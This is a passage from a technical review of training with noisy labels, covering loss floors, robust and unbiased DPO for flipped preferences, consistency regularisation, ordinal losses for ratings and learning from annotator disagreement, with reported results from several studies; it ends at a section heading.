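A training loss can be low enough to suggest that the model has memorised wrong labels. Toner and Storkey give the example of two clearly distinct classes with 40% symmetric noise. A model that can identify every true class but has no access to the recorded labels can do no better than assign probability 0.6 to the true class and 0.4 to the other, which gives an average loss of −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673. Cross-entropy training can push the loss to 0, and forward-corrected training can push it to −log 0.6 = 0.511, but only by memorising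 wrong labels.

Their remedy is to set a floor B and minimise the distance between each batch's average loss and B. Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above B, but if it falls below, the step reverses and the network partly unlearns what it has fitted. To calculate B, a team needs the overall error rate but not the full table of errors.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the floor raised accuracy from 59.9% to 76.0% for cross-entropy, from 75.1% to 82.2% for forward correction, and from 60.0% to 79.0% for generalised cross-entropy. Without the floor, forward correction beat cross-entropy by 15 points, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding if training ended before the network had memorised most errors. A version of generalised cross-entropy with extra training tricks reached 84.2% without a floor, so results for the same loss depend heavily on the training setup.

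The floor helped in 82% of Toner and Storkey's comparisons. It made cross-entropy worse on CIFAR-100 when label errors stayed within groups of similar classes, and on a set of handwritten characters when the errors depended on the image. The formula for B assumes symmetric noise, which gives the highest floor for a given error rate, so training can stop too soon when the noise is not symmetric.

The formula also assumes that every example has one clear answer. If 60% of people call an email rude, the lowest achievable loss on that email is 0.673, even if nobody makes a mistake. A floor based only on the rate of mistakes would be zero here and would let the network memorise individual opinions.

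### One error rate per example

The cat-and-dog table applies the same rates to every photograph, although people mislabel blurred pictures more often than sharp ones. In *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026) give each example its own error rate. For two classes, they assume that this rate does not depend on the example's true class, so they need to estimate one number per example instead of a table. They report good generalisation on image, audio and tabular data, with both neural networks and gradient-boosted trees.

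The error rate is hard to estimate because a single label isn't enough to tell how often people would mislabel the same photograph. The estimate has to come from similar examples or from the model's own predictions, and mistakes in it matter most for the hardest examples. In a backward correction, an error rate of 2% gives weights of 1.02 and −0.02, while a rate of 45% gives 5.5 and −4.5. If the estimate is 47% instead of 45%, the weights become 8.8 and −7.8.

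### Flipped preferences

The same methods apply to comparisons between two answers from a language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but an answer's score is a constant times the increase in its log probability during training.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that a share ε of the recorded choices is the wrong way round. Their robust DPO loss is

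[(1 − ε)L(recorded) − εL(reversed)]/(1 − 2ε),

where L(reversed) is the loss if the annotator had chosen the other answer. This is backward correction for two classes with equal error rates. At a 20% flip rate, the weights are 0.8/0.6 = 1.333 and −0.2/0.6 = −0.333.

In the earlier example of a one-point lead, the losses were 0.31 and 1.31. If the higher-scoring answer is the better one, the ordinary loss averages 0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 1.31 = 0.51 over many noisy labels, which is too high. The robust loss is −0.02 for a correct choice and 1.65 for a flipped one, and averages 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with perfect labels.

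The correction removes the bias but increases the variance of the loss on each label by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. At a 20% flip rate, the gap between the two possible losses grows from 1.00 to 1.67, so the variance rises by a factor of 2.8. At 40%, the factor is 25. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' upper limit on the trained model's error is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. Keeping that limit unchanged would therefore require 2.8 times as many comparisons at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

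### Two tests that disagree about robust DPO

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used symmetric losses instead of correction in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. One is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Its values for the two choices add to 1. In a test with 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was usually preferred, they flipped 40% of the choices. The model trained with the usual logistic loss then picked the larger digit 58.3% of the time, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss picked it 68.8% of the time.

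Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the loss

−log[(e^z + a)/(e^z + 1)], with a = ε/(1 − ε).

This is forward correction, apart from a constant. Its gradient with respect to the reward margin shrinks toward zero when the model strongly favors the response recorded as rejected, so a flipped label has little effect once the model has learned the right order. In robust DPO, the size of this gradient never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 at a 20% flip rate.

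Both teams trained Llama-3.2-3B models on Anthropic's HH dataset of human comparisons, with some of the choices flipped. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a language model judge preferred the trained model's answer. Nishimori and colleagues compared that answer with a reference answer, and Wang and colleagues compared it with one from the model before preference training, so the percentages are not comparable between the two studies.

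| Loss | Nishimori, 0% flipped | Nishimori, 20% | Nishimori, 40% | Wang, 0% flipped | Wang, 20% | Wang, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | – | – | – |
| Unbiased DPO | – | – | – | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

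Label smoothing did not help in either study. Robust DPO made no difference in the first study, but in the second it added almost 15 points when 40% of labels were flipped. One reason may be that flips did less damage in the first study, where DPO lost five points at 40%, compared with 16 in the second. Nishimori and colleagues trained for a single epoch, which leaves little time to memorise wrong choices.

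The studies also chose settings differently. Nishimori and colleagues set robust DPO's ε, the share of labels it assumes are flipped, to the exact share they had flipped. With no flips added, its loss is identical to DPO's. Wang and colleagues searched for each method's best setting, so robust DPO could also correct for mistakes already in the data. On a dataset of summary comparisons, it beat DPO by 14 points with no flips added. Existing mistakes could explain this, but changing ε also changes how strongly each comparison affects training, which might help even with perfect labels.

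Wang and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used each one to pick the best of 20 answers. Across two datasets and three flip rates, the Llama model's average win rate was 79.4% with their loss, compared with 75.5% with the ordinary loss and 75.7% with the reward-model version of robust DPO.

### Augmentation, a robust loss or both

*AUGLOSS* (Otstot, Yang and colleagues, 2022) directly compared augmentation with robust losses. It used AugMix, which blends an image with several randomly altered versions of itself and penalises the network for giving different outputs for the copies. The networks without AugMix still trained on mirrored images. One of the robust losses, α-loss, is generalised cross-entropy with q = 1 − 1/α.

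The table gives the test error in per cent, so lower is better. For the human labels, the test images had distortions such as blur or snow.

| Training labels | Test images | Neither | α-loss | AugMix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | Normal | 5.36 | 6.15 | 4.69 | 5.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric errors | Normal | 28.21 | 11.39 | 18.32 | 8.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric errors | Normal | 20.69 | 19.33 | 13.01 | 11.54 |
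| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric errors | Normal | 50.26 | 33.61 | 39.34 | 32.43 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst, human errors | Distorted | 49.25 | 39.93 | 29.73 | 21.25 |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | Distorted | 67.66 | 63.09 | 52.52 | 48.78 |

The robust loss reduced error more than augmentation did when the label errors were symmetric, but much less when they were asymmetric. In the asymmetric case, however, another robust loss, focal loss, cut the error to 13.77% without AugMix. Using both a robust loss and AugMix was better than using either alone in every row with wrong labels, but their gains overlapped. On CIFAR-100 with symmetric label errors, the robust loss alone removed 16.7 points of error and AugMix alone removed 10.9, but together they removed only 17.8.

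Even with correct CIFAR-10 labels, AugMix cut the error on distorted images from 27.57% to 12.62%, so about 15 of the 20 points it gained on the Worst labels are unrelated to label errors. The α-loss slightly increased the error on distorted images when the labels were correct, so its gains on human labeling errors (9.3 points on the Worst labels and 4.6 on CIFAR-100N) are better evidence of protection against wrong labels.

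Those gains are smaller than with artificial label errors at the same 40% rate. When the label errors were symmetric, α-loss cut the model's error on the same distorted images by 15.8 points for CIFAR-10 and 12.5 for CIFAR-100. With human label errors, the gain was about 40% smaller for CIFAR-10 and more than 60% smaller for CIFAR-100.

### When the assumed errors are not the real ones

Otstot and colleagues tuned their losses on symmetric noise, but human labeling errors aren't symmetric. Most true sweaters in Clothing1M are labeled "Knitwear", and mean absolute error would train a network to label them that way too. Loss correction could in principle recover "Sweater", because the rate of this confusion can be estimated from the hand-checked labels. However, forward correction gained less than a point on that dataset.

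A correction based on the wrong noise rate can do harm. Suppose 20% of two-class labels are wrong. If a team assumes 10%, the backward-corrected loss is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.875 instead of 1. If the team assumes 30%, the loss has no minimum, and the network can keep lowering it by becoming more confident. Wang and colleagues' loss avoids that problem and still leads to the correct answer when the assumed rate is too high. But their proof assumes that one answer in each pair is certainly better.

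Preferences often break that assumption. If 70% of people prefer answer A and nobody makes a mistake, correcting for 20% flipped labels gives A a probability of (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83. With an assumed rate of 40%, Wang and colleagues' loss treats the whole minority as error and pushes A's probability toward 1. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of symmetric losses, which can rank two answers correctly but cannot recover how strongly people prefer one to the other.

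Errors may also depend on the content of the answers. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality, and so mislabels every pair in which the older model's answer is better. Their guarantee requires an error rate below 50% in each direction, so it doesn't cover their own example. They also note that people make more mistakes when two answers are similar, but their theory doesn't account for this.

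A team can preserve more of the sincere disagreement by measuring mistakes separately, for instance with questions that have an obvious answer. If annotators get 5% of those wrong, correcting for that rate changes a recorded 70:30 split to 72:28. This works only if careless errors are about as common on difficult questions as on easy ones.

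## Can the loss function encode invariance or order?

A loss function can encode the knowledge that certain changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, or that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others. Encoding this knowledge can raise accuracy when labels are noisy if it is true of the judgement being labelled, but otherwise it adds error beyond the label noise.

### Equal outputs instead of copied labels

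Unlike augmented training, consistency regularisation gives a doubtful label only to the original example. It uses the copies only to penalise differences between their outputs and the original's. Yang and colleagues write the loss as

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ D(f(xᵢ), f(xᵢⱼ)).

Here L is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, xᵢⱼ is the j-th altered copy of xᵢ, D is the distance between two outputs or two internal representations, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the copies have no effect. As λ grows, the penalty forces the outputs to become equal, which gave the lowest variance in linear regression.

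In the earlier example, a ship is labelled "truck" and has seven altered copies. In augmented training, all eight pictures push the network towards "truck". With a consistency loss, only the original does, and the copies pull the network's output for the original towards whatever it currently predicts for them, which early in training is often "ship". This protection against the wrong label can be lost later in training, because a network that has learned to answer "truck" for all eight pictures incurs no consistency penalty.

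The method still relies on augmentation, so somebody still has to choose alterations that preserve the answer.

### Yang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100

To compare the two uses of copies, Yang and colleagues trained the same network five times per setting on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, 100 per class, with seven RandAugment copies of each image. Augmented training reached a test accuracy of 69.40%.

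| λ in the consistency loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.82% |
| 1 | 68.63% |
| 5 | 70.56% |
| 10 | 70.52% |
| 20 | 68.65% |

Augmented training outperformed training without the augmented copies by 6.6 points, and the best consistency loss outperformed augmented training by a further 1.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the copies rather than from how they were used. With a poorly chosen λ, the consistency loss did worse than augmented training.

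The consistency loss had a larger advantage over augmented training when there were fewer copies. With one copy per image, it scored 70.06%, compared with 67.92% for augmented training. Augmented training reached only 69.30% even with 15 copies.

These networks trained on CIFAR-100's official labels, so the experiment measures how efficiently each method uses copies, and says little about wrong labels.

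### When an alteration changes the answer

If an alteration changes the correct answer, a consistency loss penalizes the model for correctly giving different outputs, so its weight λ has to be finite.

The earlier example of a single feature with a correct weight of 1, and copies that add noise with variance τ² = 0.25, shows how to choose it. If the second term is λ times the average squared difference between the outputs, the estimated weight shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + 0.25λ). A very large λ would reduce it to zero, and the model would ignore a feature that matters. The expected squared error is lowest at

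λ = σ²/(Nτ²),

so noisier labels justify a stronger penalty, and more labels justify a weaker one.

With the essay raters' variance of 4, the best λ is 2 for eight essays and 0.16 for 100. Training only on the noisy copies is equivalent to fixing λ at 1. For 100 essays, this setting raises the expected squared error from 0.040 to 0.066, whereas the best λ lowers it to 0.038.

Yang and colleagues prove a more general version for linear regression. With the best λ, the consistency method's error falls to zero as the number of labels grows, while augmented training remains biased. In their simulation, ten of 30 features affected the label, and the augmented copies added noise to 24, including four of those ten. The consistency loss did better than augmented training at the best λ, which was 3.2.

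On CIFAR-100, they made the copies progressively less faithful by applying more transformations in a row, with λ fixed at 10.

| Transformations per copy | Augmented training | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.56% | 70.66% |
| 2 | 69.32% | 70.65% |
| 5 | 69.97% | 70.01% |
| 10 | 69.66% | 68.95% |

With ten transformations, the consistency loss performed worse than the alternative. Yang and colleagues think that many of the transformed copies no longer matched their labels, so the penalty wrongly forced the model's outputs to agree. A smaller λ might have prevented this, but they did not report results for one with ten transformations.

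### Consistency losses on wrong labels

Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*, measured how often a network predicted the same class for a CIFAR-100 training image and an altered version of it. This share fell as the network fitted wrong labels, and it fell furthest for the mislabelled images. We would expect this if the network memorises a label from details that an alteration can remove, such as an oddly shaped cloud behind a ship.

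Their loss uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they match and never exceeds a fixed limit. This limit prevents the enormous loss that cross-entropy can produce when a confident prediction contradicts a wrong label. One term compares the label with the network's average prediction for two altered copies of the image, and the other compares the two predictions with each other. Unlike in Yang and colleagues' version, the label still affects training on both copies.

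The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The middle column shows results for the same divergence with one altered image and no consistency term.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Divergence only | With consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 95.77 | 95.89 | 95.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 81.99 | 89.64 | 91.64 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric noise | 87.12 | 87.99 | 89.65 |
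| CIFAR-100, correct | 77.60 | 77.95 | 79.27 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric noise | 44.42 | 64.36 | 70.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric noise | 49.45 | 49.36 | 63.70 |
| WebVision, 50 classes, natural errors | 70.69 | 74.56 | 77.99 |

On CIFAR-100, the consistency version added 1.3 points with correct labels, 5.8 with symmetric noise and 14.3 with asymmetric noise. An older loss that mixes each label with the network's own prediction did slightly better with asymmetric noise, at 64.67%, so consistency is not the only way to get that gain. The WebVision result is especially useful because the dataset's label errors are natural. DivideMix, a far more complicated method, scored 76.32% on WebVision with the same type of network.

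Another test on CIFAR-100, with 40% noise, separates the effect of the consistency term from that of the extra copy. The divergence loss scored 71.0% with one altered image and 68.7% with the average of two. Adding the consistency term to the two-image version raised its score to 74.3%. Because Englesson and Azizpour knew which labels were wrong, they could also apply the full loss to only some of the images. It scored 74.1% when applied only to the mislabelled images and 72.9% when applied only to the correctly labelled ones.

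Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) later found gains of a similar size inside a larger system, in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*. They removed 20 of CIFAR-100's classes but kept their pictures under labels from the other 80, then corrupted half the remaining labels. Their method, which first sorts images by how trustworthy their labels look, scored 56.75% without consistency terms. Requiring similar predictions for two versions of an image raised that to 59.66%. Adding two more terms, for similar predictions on neighbouring images and similar internal features, raised it to 62.90%.

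*Self-Distillation from the Last Mini-Batch for Consistency Regularization* (2022) also applies consistency over time, by encouraging a network's predictions to match those from the previous training step. On CIFAR-100, this added 2.38 points at 10% symmetric noise and 4.44 at 60%.

None of this corrects an error that follows a pattern. A network that calls every sweater "Knitwear", whatever the crop, is perfectly consistent.

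### Paraphrases and reward models

For a reward model that predicts a numerical rating s for an answer y to a question x, *reWordBench* (2025) uses the loss

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where ỹ is a paraphrase of the answer and α plays the part of λ. Suppose a person rated the answer 4, and the model gives it 3.5 but gives the paraphrase 2.5. The first term is 0.25 and the second is α. Training can reduce the second by bringing the two scores together, without treating the 4 as a second, independent rating.

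Models trained this way became more robust as α increased, including to changes other than paraphrasing. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar result for models that score a robot's actions against a written instruction. Penalizing differences in score between paraphrases of the same instruction improved both accuracy and stability. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases after training helped less and required more queries.

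### Ratings have an order

Standard classification treats the ratings 1 to 5 as five unrelated classes. Suppose the label is 5 and a model gives that rating a probability of 0.1. The cross-entropy loss is then 2.30 whether the model puts the other 0.9 on a rating of 4 or a rating of 1.

An ordinal loss uses the order. The model gives each input a single score s, and thresholds ζ₁ to ζ₄ divide the line of possible scores into five intervals. In the ordered logit model, the probability of a rating of k or lower is

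P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζₖ − s), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

The probability of exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula, and the cumulative-threshold loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The all-threshold loss is stricter. It adds a penalty for every threshold, with the largest penalties for thresholds on the wrong side of the score.

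The table shows both losses for a label of 5, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3.

| Model's rating | Score s | Cumulative-threshold loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.05 | 4.72 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.01 | 9.68 |
| 1 | −4 | 7.00 | 16.37 |

The penalty for predicting 1 is about five times the penalty for predicting 4 under the first loss and almost ten times under the second. This works much better for a rater who hesitates between neighbouring ratings than for one who misreads the scale and records 5 for a terrible answer. If the model correctly scores that answer at −4, the mistaken label pushes the score up with a strength of 1.00 under the cumulative loss and 3.68 under the all-threshold loss. For a 4 recorded as 5, the strengths are only 0.73 and 1.05. Ordinal losses should therefore handle small labelling errors better than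 large ones.

### A reward model for graded preferences

People who compare two answers often say how much better one is. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the ordered logit model to such judgements. The score s becomes the difference between the two answers' rewards, and six thresholds divide it into seven levels, from "significantly worse" (−3) through a tie (0) to "significantly better" (+3). Training fits the rewards and thresholds together. In the version that usually worked best, the thresholds are symmetric around zero, so swapping the two answers changes only the sign of the judgement.

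They trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on HelpSteer2, a public set of human comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. The model made 433 errors when trained with the ordinary binary loss and 282 with the ordinal loss, or 35% fewer.

When the model preferred the worse answer, the average gap between the rewards fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as a large improvement in calibration. Some of the drop may only reflect a smaller reward scale, because they penalise large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small, and the binary loss has no such penalty. Dividing all the binary model's rewards by eight would shrink its gaps by a similar amount without changing any rankings.

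Other losses also use the strength of a preference, but with numbers that developers choose by hand. They require a larger score gap for stronger preferences, multiply the loss by the strength, or turn the strength into a soft label such as 0.95. The table compares average RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Data and model | Fixed lead | Scaled loss | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
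| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned thresholds have the highest average over the six rows, 78.5% against 76.8% for the scaled loss, but they score highest in only three. The evidence for using graded preferences is stronger than the evidence for using them through learned thresholds.

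### What noise did to the ordinal model

Afsharrad and colleagues then retrained the Llama model on corrupted HelpSteer2 labels. They either moved a label one level up or down at random, or replaced it with a random level.

| Share of labels changed | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
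| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving labels by one level had little effect, even when every label was moved. The paper calls this "systematic" noise and credits the learned thresholds with compensating for it, but each label moved in a random direction, so there was little systematic bias to compensate for. A one-level move also never reverses a preference, since it turns "slightly better" into either a tie or a stronger preference for the same answer.

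A consistent bias would be a harder test. The thresholds can adjust if annotators always exaggerate, but thresholds that are symmetric around zero cannot adjust if annotators always favour the answer shown first, because symmetry makes a reward difference of zero mean a tie.

Random replacement is more damaging because it reverses many preferences. When it affects half the labels, it reverses about 21% of clear preferences, and accuracy falls by 8.6 points. Afsharrad and colleagues trained no binary model on the corrupted labels, so the experiment doesn't establish that the ordinal loss made the model robust. They also used a single random seed, and the slightly higher score with every label moved suggests that differences of a few points may be due to chance.

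### Learning the state of a disease from "better", "stable" and "worse"

A similar loss can recover a continuous quantity that nobody has labelled. In *Learning Disease State from Noisy Ordinal Disease Progression Labels*, Schmidt, Heidrich and colleagues (2025) studied neovascular age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that doctors monitor with retinal scans. Their training data consisted of 14,496 pairs of scans from successive visits by 68 patients. Eye specialists had marked each pair as better, stable, worse or impossible to grade.

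The network computes a number z from each scan alone. The predicted change is σ(z₁ − z₂), with a target of 1 for "better", 0.5 for "stable" and 0 for "worse". Reversing the order of the scans turns a prediction p into 1 − p. This design assumes that the disease varies along a single dimension and that "stable" lies halfway between "better" and "worse".

Neighbouring slices of the same eye sometimes looked alike but had different labels, so Schmidt and colleagues also modelled label noise. They gave each training pair its own number γ and changed the prediction to σ(γ(z₁ − z₂)). A penalty keeps γ close to 1 unless lowering it reduces the loss enough.

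Suppose z₁ − z₂ is 2, which indicates "better", but the label is "worse". With γ = 1, the loss is 2.13 and its gradient with respect to the difference is 0.88, so training lowers the difference. With γ = 0.5, the loss is 1.31 plus a penalty of 0.15, and the gradient is only 0.37. Training can therefore reduce the influence of a label that contradicts the scans by lowering γ. The learned values are consistent with this, since γ fell below 0.85 in 24% of cases where neighbouring slices had the labels "better" and "worse", compared with about 8% where the labels agreed.

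"Stable" labels are an exception because their target is 0.5, and a lower γ always brings the prediction closer to 0.5, whether or not the label is right. Schmidt and colleagues did find that the model gave this class lower values of γ.

On the original task, the built-in assumptions did not clearly help. An ordinary classifier had an F1 score of 70%, against 61% for the ordinal model and 60% when it also estimated noise, while balanced accuracy was about 60% for all three. The assumptions did help when Schmidt and colleagues applied the networks to 1,998 scans from another collection, labelled for whether the disease was active, which the networks had not been trained to predict. With only a few labelled scans per class to set a cut-off on z, the ordinal model was more accurate than a classifier built on the ordinary network's features. The version with noise estimation performed best when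 labelled scans were scarcest.

Part of this advantage probably comes from having to learn only one cut-off on one number, which takes far fewer examples than learning to weigh many features. A correct inductive bias is supposed to help in this way. However, the new scans came from the same make of scanner, so they are a limited test of how well the learned scale generalizes.

### When the invariance or the order is false

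An invariance can hold for one labelling task and fail for another. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that lowering the pitch of a recording can make the speaker sound less excited, even though the words stay the same. A consistency penalty would train an emotion model to ignore pitch, and a larger λ would strengthen that effect. The survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) notes that alterations common for photographs may make no clinical sense for medical images. For instance, mirroring a chest scan moves the heart to the wrong side.

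A loss function can also impose an order that the labels don't have. Anger, fear and sadness have no natural sequence, so a loss that places them on a line would penalize some confusions more than others for no reason.

A model trained with the cumulative loss can miss a split in opinion even when the scale is properly ordered. Suppose half of all readers rate a joke 5 and the other half rate it 1. With the thresholds used above, the loss is lowest at a score of 0, where the model gives a probability of 46% to a rating of 3 and only 5% each to 1 and 5. The model therefore predicts that most people will find the joke mediocre, although nobody does. A model trained with cross-entropy over five separate classes could represent the split.

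Raters may also agree on the order but use the scale differently. Annotators in *SHOE* (2026) rated similarity from 0 to 4. One gave more zeros than the others, another gave more fours, and two stayed near the middle. *VetScore* (2026) asked veterinary students and practitioners to rate how harmful a claim could be, and found large differences in their thresholds. The differences were systematic, so they reflected habits more than carelessness.

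Suppose a lenient rater has thresholds of −4, −2, 0 and 2, and a strict rater has thresholds of −2, 0, 2 and 4. An answer with a score of 1 will typically get a rating of 4 from the lenient rater and 3 from the strict one. If the lenient rater received most of the short answers, a model with one set of thresholds for both raters would learn to give short answers higher scores.

The many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to ratings of hate speech, estimates each rater's severity on the same scale as the comments. *VetScore* also estimates separate thresholds for each rater, which accounts for people who avoid the ends of the scale. Both methods require a record of who gave each rating and enough overlap between raters to tell a strict rater from a bad batch of answers.

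Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because if one person judges both answers, or both scans, any constant harshness in their grading cancels out of the difference. Schmidt and colleagues give a related reason for using pairs, which is that clinicians are thought to judge a change more easily and with less bias than they assign a severity grade. But if two people value different things in an answer, that difference does not cancel, and a single score for each answer cannot be right for both.

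## Should a model learn the disagreement between annotators?

A model should usually learn the disagreement if careful people answer the same question differently and somebody will use the resulting probabilities. A model trained on annotators' individual answers is much better at identifying which items divide people than one trained on majority votes. Training on individual answers has seldom made a model much better at predicting the majority's answer, though, and it can teach the model to imitate annotators' careless mistakes.

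### Error or information

Teams usually treat disagreement between annotators as error. They collect several labels for each item, keep the majority's answer and sometimes discard items with low agreement. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts this for questions such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Plank calls plausible differences "human label variation" and reserves "error" for mistakes such as lapses of attention.

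Annotators often disagree on subjective questions. Cohen's kappa is 0 when two annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for the emotion labels in GoEmotions and 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset.

Majority voting can even add noise, as Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Suppose 60% of people find a certain phrase hateful, and two posts contain it. If a different set of three people labels each post, the majority calls a given post hateful 65% of the time, so the two posts get opposite labels 46% of the time. When that happens, the model is trained to fit a difference that isn't in the text. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, also objects on political grounds, arguing that on questions such as toxicity, the largest demographic group among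 the annotators outvotes the groups with the most direct experience of abuse.

### Telling a mistake from an opinion

Suppose everybody in one office finds an email rude, but each person misclicks 30% of the time. In another office nobody misclicks, but three people in ten find the same email polite. A single label has a 70% chance of being "rude" in either office, so we cannot tell from it whether the annotators misclicked or disagreed. Collecting one label from each of 100 people would not help, because both offices would give a split of about 70:30.

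Asking the same people again separates the two cases. The careless annotators repeat their first answer only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while the sincere ones repeat it every time. Labels on other items also help, because a person who finds one blunt email polite will probably find others polite too, whereas misclicks follow no pattern.

Annotators' explanations can also help distinguish mistakes from legitimate disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how *VariErr NLI* (2024) used them for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. A label is probably a mistake if the annotator who chose it rejects it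 on a second look, and probably a legitimate reading if colleagues who chose differently accept it.

In an example from *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), the text says that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the statement says that Stephanopoulos has a very large pundit following. The labels split 40:30:30, and one explanation was that "most pundits" could also mean a very large following. Agreement can be misleading too, since *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that annotators sometimes chose the same label for different reasons.

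### Training on the annotators' shares

Soft-label training uses the shares of annotators as the target. If seven of ten annotators call an email rude and the model gives "rude" a probability of p, the cross-entropy loss is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p).

This is the average of the losses on the ten individual labels. With the majority label, the loss is −log p. The table compares the two losses. A positive push raises p and a negative one lowers it.

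| Predicted p for "rude" | Loss, majority label | Push | Loss, 7:3 target | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | +0.50 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | +0.10 | 0.76 | −0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.01 | 1.39 | −0.29 |

Training on the majority label keeps raising p, the model's probability for that label, however confident the model already is. With the soft target, training lowers p once it exceeds 0.7, so a network that memorises this email's target learns the annotators' split.

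Labels from only a few annotators give a poor estimate of that split. With three annotators, the estimated share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error of the estimate is 0.26 with three annotators, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with 100.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how well a few labels per item capture annotator disagreement in ChaosNLI, which has 100 labels for each of 3,113 NLI items. Kohli measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the answers split evenly. The entropy of three labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten labels and 0.85 with 20.

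Kohli then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, either on majority labels or on the share of annotators who chose each label, with the number of annotators varied. The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and people's answers, which is zero for a perfect match. The correlation measures how closely the model's uncertainty follows people's disagreement.

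| Training target | Distance from people's answers | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.232 | 0.482 |
| Shares of 3 annotators | 0.154 | 0.569 |
| Shares of 10 annotators | 0.144 | 0.608 |
| Shares of 20 annotators | 0.140 | 0.633 |
| Shares of 100 annotators | 0.135 | 0.652 |

Training on the share of three annotators who chose each label produced a better model than training on majority labels, even though each share was a poor estimate. Errors in the shares are independent, so they partly average out over the 2,179 training items. Majority labels overstate agreement on every contested item, so their errors don't average out. Kohli used all 100 labels for each validation item to decide when to stop training, so a team with only three labels per item, including for validation, might gain less.

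Label smoothing couldn't replace the real shares because it softens every target equally, regardless of which items divide people. The correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every smoothing strength Kohli tried. However, accuracy on the majority's answer was similar with majority labels (76.9%) and soft labels (77.8%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A separate output for each annotator

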